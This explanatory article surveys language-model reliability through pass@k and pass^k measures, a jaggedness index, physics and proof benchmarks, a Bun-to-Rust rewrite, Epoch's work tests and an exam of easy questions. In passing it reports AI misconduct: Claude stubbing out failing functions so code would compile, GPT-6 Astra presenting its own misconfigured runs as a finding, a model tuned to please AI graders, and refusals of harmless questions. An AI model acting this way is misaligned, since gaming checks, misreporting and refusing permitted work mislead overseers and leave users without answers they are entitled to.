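# Where current language models are reliable and where they fail

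## What does it mean for a language model to be reliable?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. These models run chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and agents, in which a model acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The strongest models of late 2026 have written proofs of famous conjectures in a form that a computer can check line by line. But models of the same generation still miscount the objects in a picture, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues found in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of elementary questions.

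In everyday use, something is reliable if people can count on it the next time. For language models, the word covers several properties, and a model can have some without the others. Researchers also measure these properties in different ways. This is largely because of how a model produces text.

### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of a few hundred words takes hundreds of steps. To train the network, developers run it over enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers after each prediction, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability.

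*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows the process on a small scale with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia encoded boards and moves using 17 tokens, generated a million solved games from random starting boards, and trained a small model to continue them. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new boards, nearly always with the exact moves of the algorithm that had generated the training games. Memorization cannot explain this result, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

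Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from solved. It made a few needless moves, the first of which it had given probabilities above 97%, and then lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It failed because its million training games most likely contained no easy boards. Random boards are almost always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. A commercial model learns from far more varied text, so its failures may have other causes. But the puzzle does show that a model can be nearly perfect on hard cases and still fail on the easiest one.

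Bhatia always took the most probable token, but chatbots usually draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.2 comes up about one time in five. This is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Once two replies differ by a single token, each continues from a different text, and they may reach different conclusions. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens; at zero, it always takes the most probable one.

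Even then the answers can vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list the remaining causes in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Computers round decimal numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition. That order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they are enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

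### Further training, working and tools

A network that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. In one method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second network to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. This makes replies more helpful and polite, but it also rewards whatever the raters liked, which may include confident mistakes they could not check.

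Another method replaces the rater with a program. The model tries a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, along these lines. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, DeepSeek's method compares groups of the model's outputs against predefined rules. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, points out that such training works for mathematics and code, where answers can be checked or tested, but that no comparable check exists for creative writing or philosophy. Models should therefore improve fastest in subjects where a program can mark their answers.

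Models also learn to write out working before they answer. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written instead of having to produce the final answer in one step. Providers let users set the reasoning effort, which is the amount of working a model may write. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 29 tokens of working per question at low effort and 6,616 at high effort. Because of such differences, a test score is hard to interpret without the effort setting.

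Reliability also depends on tools. A model that multiplies badly on its own may multiply perfectly when it can run code. The software that supplies tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, and a failure may come from the harness as easily as from the model. A finding about the model alone may therefore not hold for the whole system, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) separates measurements of the two.

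### Four things that "reliable" can mean

Suppose a company wants a model to handle customer requests. At a minimum, the model needs ability, which means that it processes a cancellation correctly at least some of the time. The company would also want consistency, which means that the model handles the same request correctly every time. Robustness means that the model also succeeds on close variants of a request, so that a customer who writes "end my plan" gets the same result as one who writes "cancel my subscription". If the model makes a mistake, the company would want some sign of it, such as low stated confidence, so that an employee can step in.

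Accuracy, consistency and robustness do not guarantee one another unless a model is perfect. A model that succeeded on every attempt at every wording would be consistent and robust, but a lower accuracy figure does not show whether a model is either. For example, two models may each fail one time in ten, one always on the same kind of request and the other at random. A company that knows which kind of request the first model fails on can send those requests to its staff, but it would have to check all of the second model's answers.

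Rabanser and colleagues took their scheme from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They measure consistency, robustness and predictability (whether confidence tracks success) separately from accuracy. They also measure safety, meaning how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same dimensions and adds two for systems that act on the world or keep a memory: whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can govern them.

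To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The value is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The measure is designed to isolate repeatability and leave correctness to the accuracy score, so the two scores only make sense together.

The researchers applied their measures to 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, using one set of agent tasks in web research and file handling and another in airline customer service. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those 24 months. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a problem and so vary more from run to run. Most models handled failing tools and reformatted data well, but many did worse when the researchers only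 reworded the instructions. The study used only two task sets, with one harness for each, and came too early to include the strongest models of late 2026. The distinction between accuracy and the other properties does not depend on these results.

How much reliability matters depends on who checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

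### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Ability and consistency have standard measures. A researcher puts the same question to a model n times and counts the correct answers, c. Then, for any number of attempts k up to n:

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The first formula estimates the chance that a single answer is correct. The pass@k formula estimates the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, and pass^k (spoken "pass hat k") estimates the chance that all k are. A benchmark score is the average of one of these estimates over a fixed set of test questions.

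A developer could truthfully advertise any of three figures for the same set of answers. If a model answers a question six times and gets five right, pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. All 15 ways to pick four of the six answers include a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

If attempts are independent and the model's true chance of success on the question is θ, its chance of k successes in a row is θ^k, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sets out. Using 5/6 for θ gives a 48% chance of four successes in a row. But 5/6 is only an estimate from six answers, and raising a noisy estimate to a power gives too high a figure on average. The counting formula avoids that bias, although no formula can give a very precise estimate from six answers.

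Which measure a user should care about depends on whether something can check the answers. Researchers first used pass@k for programming, where automatic tests can pick the one working program out of a hundred attempts. It also suits proofs that a computer checks, since failed attempts cost only money. But an agent handling a customer's refund gets one attempt, and the company needs the next thousand customers to be served correctly too. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for that situation in *τ-bench*. They had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, then compared the company's database with the state it should have reached. GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all of eight attempts.

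If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The actual figure was 25%, which means that the model handled a fair number of tasks dependably and that its failures were concentrated in others.

When accuracy is high, the chance of being right every time still falls with repeated attempts, but more slowly. A model that is right 99% of the time on each attempt has about an 85% chance of being right sixteen times in a row, if the attempts are independent (0.99^16). Kelly and colleagues require sixteen correct answers, four to each of four versions of a question, so a single score measures both consistency and robustness.

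A model's average success rate doesn't determine how consistently it solves the same task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each task its own probability of success for a given agent and treats repeated attempts as independent draws with that same probability. Two models can therefore both average 90% but differ greatly in pass^16, the chance of solving a task in all 16 attempts. If one model always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, its pass^16 is 90%. If the other has a 90% chance of solving each task, its pass^16 is about 19%. A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish them, however many tasks it contains. Much evaluation is done this way, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only pass@1, too often from a single run, and for rarely stating how many runs they made.

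### Jaggedness

A language model can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one, an unevenness researchers call jaggedness. This means we can't judge its reliability by extrapolating from one skill to another, as we do with people. When someone can do calculus, we assume they can count and don't test it.

Morris and colleagues trace the observation that machine abilities are uneven to Hans Moravec. He noted in 1988 that machines could surpass people at some tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones, and that reasoning took little computation compared with perception. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in a paper on a field experiment with knowledge workers. They found that how hard a task seems to people does not show whether AI can do it. A year later Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, popularised the phrase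 "jagged intelligence". In a post that Metz quotes, he wrote that some things work extremely well, others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which". Karpathy contrasted this with human brains, in which many abilities are correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood.

Examples of what language models do well and badly soon go out of date. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 a Google model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. Metz describes an engineer who had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive. They advised him to walk. Metz adds that by April 2026 many of the weaknesses that Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had disappeared.

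Researchers disagree about which weaknesses remain. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 experiment, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), after working with one of the strongest current models, that jaggedness is now about gaps in taste and judgement rather than simple errors. When asked to recreate a famously hard literature course, the model first built an accurate but joyless website and did not detect the problem. Mollick's view seems to conflict with Humanity's First Exam, but his evidence comes from a few large projects by one experienced user, while Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that earlier models had failed. Simple errors may well have become rare in ordinary use but still be easy to find when someone looks for them.

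Performance also remains uneven within professional work. OpenAI's own study of coding agents, *Research acceleration* (2026), has the phrase "jagged frontier" in its title. Citing that study, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model).

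### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed an index in January 2026. It starts from a set of N tasks and a sample of people who have done them. For each task i, the model's score x is converted into a z-score, its distance from the human average μ in units of the human standard deviation σ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ, capped at −C and +C

Morris and colleagues suggest C = 3 as an example. The cap stops one vastly superhuman result from swamping everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped scores around their mean z̄:

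J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

J is zero if a model is better than people by the same amount on every task, or worse by the same amount on every task, so a perfectly smooth model can still be terrible at all of them.

The paper illustrates the method with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition scored out of 15, on which people average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles, on which people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

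| Model | AIME score | z-score | ARC score | z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is both better and smoother on these figures, but two tasks are weak evidence. With N = 2, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores, and a different pair of tests could have raised it. A perfect 15 on the mathematics test gives a z-score of only 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room to improve there, and progress on the puzzles was bound to shrink the index whatever happened to its mathematical ability. The human comparison groups also differ, because the people who take AIME are a selected group of strong students. Morris and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration of the method and leave real measurement to later work.

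Because people are uneven too, Morris and colleagues designed the index to compare a model with a whole population. A model that shared the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth. Jaggedness therefore describes a mismatch with human expectations, which is useful for anyone deciding when to trust a model. A model's jaggedness would change if the comparison group changed, for example from average adults to experts, even if the model stayed the same.

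Measuring models against people also gives easy tasks a lot of weight. Suppose people average 98% on a counting test with a standard deviation of two points. A model that scores 92% then gets a z-score of −3, the minimum. On a hard exam where the standard deviation is 20 points, the same six-point shortfall gives a z-score of only −0.3. This matches the intuition that a mistake in counting is more surprising than a mistake in calculus. But a z-score based on average accuracy still cannot distinguish a model that always fails the same few questions from one that occasionally fails any of them. Replacing x with pass^k would fix this for the model's score, though the human baseline would then need repeated attempts too. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, gave each person only one attempt at each question.

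## What do the strongest models now do reliably?

The strongest models of autumn 2026 do best at research calculations, formal proofs and programming. They score close to the maximum on some of the hardest tests in these fields. OpenAI's announcement of its September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a computer-security test. A program can mark both tests. Models do less well on work that only a person can judge, with some exceptions.

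### Calculations in theoretical physics

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists for the hardest calculations they could supply from current research. Each needed a known answer that was easy to verify, hard to guess and absent from the published literature. The resulting 50 problems cover subjects from fluid flow to gravity. None was an important open question, and a world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical one without AI in about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from a recent paper of their own and changed its conditions, so a solver has to find the original method, reconstruct it and adapt it.

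One problem concerns the Page time of a black hole, roughly the moment when information starts to come back out. An earlier paper gave the calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem is set in four dimensions. The solver has to rewrite the equations for four dimensions. These have no exact solution, so the solver must also write a program to solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations break down. Suvrat Raju, an author of both papers, needed about a day to solve the problem. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

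Chandra and colleagues tested five agents at the highest reasoning effort available. Each agent worked alone and without hints, could run code, and usually had up to eight hours per problem. The researchers tested the agents with and without web search, and graded only the final answers, which were numbers.

| Model | Correct with web search (of 50) | Correct without (of 50) | Total cost with web search, at list prices |
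|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

GPT-6 Astra's calculations cost about $2.30 each. With web search, it failed only one problem, which no agent solved. The task was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution involves a play on the question's terms.

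At first the researchers counted several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model. The answers are numbers that nobody could match by luck, so the agreement is strong evidence that the model was right. But the researchers describe looking for errors only where the model and the expert disagreed, so they could have missed a mistake that both had made. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

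Each agent attempted each problem once in each condition, so the scores are estimates of pass@1. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 out of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to nearly 100% for its true success rate on similar problems. The scores also don't show whether it would solve the same 49 problems again. There are signs that other agents would not repeat their results exactly. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 failed two problems with web search that it had solved without search, in one case because it took starting data from a related paper instead of from the question.

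On *Physics* (2025), a test of university-level problems, GPT-6 Astra gets 90.4%, lower than its score on the harder research problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gets 88.2%, although it solved far fewer of the research problems. If the remaining tenth of the university questions were simply difficult, the weaker model should have fallen further behind. Faulty reference answers or marking would better explain the small gap, and Chandra and colleagues cite work suggesting that some physics benchmarks have this problem.

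### A proof that a computer can check

A physicist who uses one of these agents still has to decide whether to believe its answer, but in mathematics a proof checker can settle the matter. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if the hypothesis is true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

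On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The release contained 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no conventional paper. A program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps, regardless of who wrote it or how plausible it looks.

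The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to judge that. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had carefully vetted the statement, which is part of Lean's shared library of mathematics. Volunteers confirmed that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

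Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel without an error. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists a separate checker that accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

Finding the proof took much longer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a press report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. One success was enough because the checkers would have rejected a faulty proof. The proof is therefore evidence of pass@k for a large, unknown k and gives no success rate. The same press report mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt each. Expert guidance is evidently not always necessary, but a list of successes does not show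 how many prompts failed.

A checked proof may also be hard to learn from. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account with the help of three AI systems. The November 22 version was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove, although the Lean code had already established the result.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Most software has no proof of correctness, but it often has tests, which a model can use to check its work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a model doing this on a large project. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The job took 11 days and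 would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of the code, so they could run unchanged on the new one. Sumner gives figures for three platforms, and the tests make more than a million checks on each. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Typically, one copy wrote code, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes and were told to assume the code was wrong.

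None of the first full draft worked. After some reorganisation, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked on the tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The agents did not skip or delete any tests, and Sumner adopted the new code once every test passed on all six platforms.

Even with the tests, Claude needed supervision. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the output and corrected the instructions. Early on, some copies of Claude ran version-control commands that interfered with the others' work. When the task was to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Code can compile with these functions missing,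 but the tests and reviewers could catch the problem.

The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from putting a necessary operation inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of finished releases, so the operation no longer ran. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has used it since June 17, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased version's number in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner's project was unusually well suited to automatic checking because the old program already defined what the new one should do, whereas a team writing a new program has to decide that itself.

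### Work that people have to judge

Results are weaker when people judge a model's output as they would a colleague's. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. It adds that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

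In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its index of general capability, along with four others. None met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Some of the October mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

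Freelance projects are harder still. The Remote Labor Index covers paid work such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's launch. The newer models also had better harnesses, so not all of the gain comes from the models.

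### Does automatic checking explain the strengths?

A common explanation for this pattern is that models are strongest where a program can check their answers, because developers can reward correct answers in training and users can discard wrong ones. Both effects could be at work. The Riemann proof and the Bun rewrite relied on a checker or a test suite to reject a great deal of faulty work. In TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each problem, so its score must come from the model and the tools it used, not from discarding wrong answers. This fits the idea that training on checkable answers works.

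Games also fit this pattern, since a program can check whether the player won. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

Models also do worse on tasks where the results are hard to check. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, when a problem proves too hard, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting one, and the new problems they suggest focus on uninteresting details. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it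 is very good at producing what an AI grader would score highly.

However, tasks with checkable answers also tend to have clear instructions, so models may do well on them because the user's request is less ambiguous. Epoch's results cannot separate the effect of clear instructions from the effect of checkable answers.

Automatic checking is also not enough to make a model strong. Developers could generate millions of pictures with a known number of objects in them, but leading models still miscount. A model can also be better in one checkable field than in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on the mathematics part of Epoch's index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software, 164 points to 167. Its successor shows a similar gap. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 professional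 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but call it bad at software engineering. Developers' choices about what to train on probably matter as well.

Some strengths have no automatic check at all. Chatbots write fluent prose and translate between widely spoken languages, though no program can settle whether a story is moving or a translation has the right tone. Ordinary training on text can account for much of this, because the text includes a great deal of good writing and many documents in more than one language. It may also account for part of the physics result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 problems without web search, many of which needed formulas from the research literature, so they must have memorised much of it. (Models are less dependable on facts in general, where they often guess.)

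Creative work is harder to assess. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with readers, and from that one prompt it made a video with a twist ending. He rates the video at about the level of a human expert, but this is one person's opinion of one showpiece, and it fits poorly with Epoch's cluttered chart.

But Epoch has also dropped a basic chart-making task from its test, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate that step. A person can judge such a chart at a glance, so no automated check is needed.

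## How often do the best models fail on easy questions?

Whenever a company releases a new model, screenshots of models making obvious mistakes, such as miscounting the mugs on a table, spread on social media. The screenshots don't show how often these mistakes happen. Kelly and colleagues at Google built Humanity's First Exam to measure this, starting from posts of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in their study, answers 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and nearly all of its errors are on about a dozen questions.

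### How the exam works

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants that need the same skill. In 79 families, the questions come with pictures. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them (four). Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). The other questions in that family ask for the colours of second letters, vowels and second consonants, each in a different picture. The remaining 57 families use only text and include tasks such as sorting a list, reversing a string of letters or answering in a restricted format.

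The researchers wrote the original questions in May and June 2026. They kept a question only if at least one of five models then available got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be easy to explain, need no expertise and make a model's failure look absurd. At least one model from a slightly larger panel had to fail on the variants too. Four people then tried each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the researchers dropped the whole family if fewer than three of them got it right. Finally, the researchers checked for ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers, and dropped nearly half of the remaining families as a result.

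Eighteen models each answered every question six times, without searching the web or running code. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared their answers with the reference answers. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged only 3% of them possibly correct, so marking errors can explain very little of the results below.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

The exam's main score is the chance that a model answers correctly sixteen times in a row, four times on each question in a family. Kelly and colleagues estimate it from the six recorded answers with the pass^k formula and average it over the families. The last column of this table shows the single-attempt figure raised to the sixteenth power, which is what the score would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

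| Model | Correct on a single attempt | All sixteen correct | All sixteen, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

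Every model does much better than it would if its errors were independent, so its errors must cluster on particular questions, as GPT-4o's did on particular tasks in τ-bench. The exact ranking is less certain than the clustering, because with 136 families the margin of error is about four points for GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly eight for Claude Opus 5.5.

GPT-6.2 Astra gave about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts. Judging by its scores, most of them came from around 11 questions that it got wrong practically every time. Its chance of getting a question right at least once in four attempts is 97.9%, hardly better than its chance on a single attempt, so asking again would almost never help. Claude Opus 5.5's results vary more between attempts, and its chance rises from 91.2% on one attempt to 94.2% over four. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the main score comes from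 questions that a model always fails and half from questions that it sometimes fails.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because the top models get at least one of the sixteen answers right in practically every family. But a model can pass that test while failing one of the four questions every time. Among the twelve best models, most families with any failures had them on only one question. A model that counts the mugs correctly in three pictures clearly has some ability to count, but it still gives a wrong answer to a user with the fourth picture.

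Models from different companies also tend to fail the same questions. In one family of four similar questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question at least once. The models failed that question in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three in 11 of 324. The researchers had checked that its answer was unambiguous. Using a second model to check the first therefore catches fewer errors than you would expect from their separate scores.

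### Mostly failures of perception

The nine best models score between 83% and 97% on text-only question families, but between 64% and 89% on those with pictures. The size of the drop varies a lot by model. GPT-6.2 Astra loses 8 points, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 loses 46.

To find the causes, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read a failed response for each question that a model got wrong, along with the picture and the reference answer. It attributed 73% of wrong answers to misperceiving the picture. The most common misperceptions were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23%. People only spot-checked these labels, and Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the models in the study. But Gemini 4 Carbon, given the same task, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed nearly the same share of wrong answers to misperception.

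In about 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element (Gemini 4 Carbon's estimate was 32%). A count of seven instead of eight is harder to notice than an absurd answer. Overlapping or partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to the failure in 16% of cases.

Some errors don't involve pictures. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed the condition that the answer depends on. The smallest models also made mistakes in simple procedures on text. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

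Some failures are refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts, although the questions are harmless. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its main score from 63.0% to 67.4%. The researchers count them as failures, which is reasonable from the point of view of someone who needs an answer, but it means the score doesn't measure perception and reasoning alone.

Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Hedging is a useful warning only if a model does it less often when it is right. The researchers didn't label hedging in correct answers, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's models are easier to rely on.

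### When more working helps

Although the questions are easy for people, written working makes a large difference to how well models answer some of them and almost none to others. The next table shows the chance of sixteen correct answers at low effort and at the highest effort tested. The mathematical and algorithmic families include arithmetic, sorting and editing strings. The vision families include counting objects, naming colours and following arrows.

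| Model | Mathematical and algorithmic, low effort | Mathematical and algorithmic, highest effort | Vision, low effort | Vision, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% | 85.3% | 35.9% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% |

Higher effort raises Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic families but only 3.1 on vision. The vision gain could easily be chance, because there are just 51 vision families. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 improves substantially on vision and Gemini 4 Hydrogen gets worse. Across the 18 models, though, higher effort adds an average of 28.5 points on questions about obeying restrictions and 1.9 on counting objects.

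A small amount of working can make a model much more reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra writes an average of 14 tokens per question at low effort and 204 at its highest setting, and this increase raises it from 57% to 98% on the mathematical and algorithmic families. Gemini 3.6 Flash gets all sixteen answers right in only 8.0% of families when it writes no working. About 1,000 tokens of working raise this to 36.6%, and roughly 2,500 more raise it only to 44.7%.

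Working probably helps so much less with pictures because of how models take them in. In many models, a part of the network called the vision encoder converts the picture into tokens before the model begins to write. If those tokens leave out the edge of a key behind another key, written working cannot recover it. With a list of words, everything the model needs is in the text, and working lets it go through the list item by item. Kelly and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an experiment with clocks, described below, supports it.

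### How people do on the same questions

The researchers selected exam questions that some model had failed, so GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% probably overstates how often it fails on easy questions in everyday use, though the exam results can't be used to estimate by how much.

The selection also distorts comparisons over time, because the models used to find the questions were bound to do badly on them. One of these, GPT-5.5, gets all sixteen answers right in 51.7% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra does so in 92.4%, but not all of that difference is progress. OpenAI's Sol models make a fairer comparison because none of them was on the panel, and they still show fast improvement, from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

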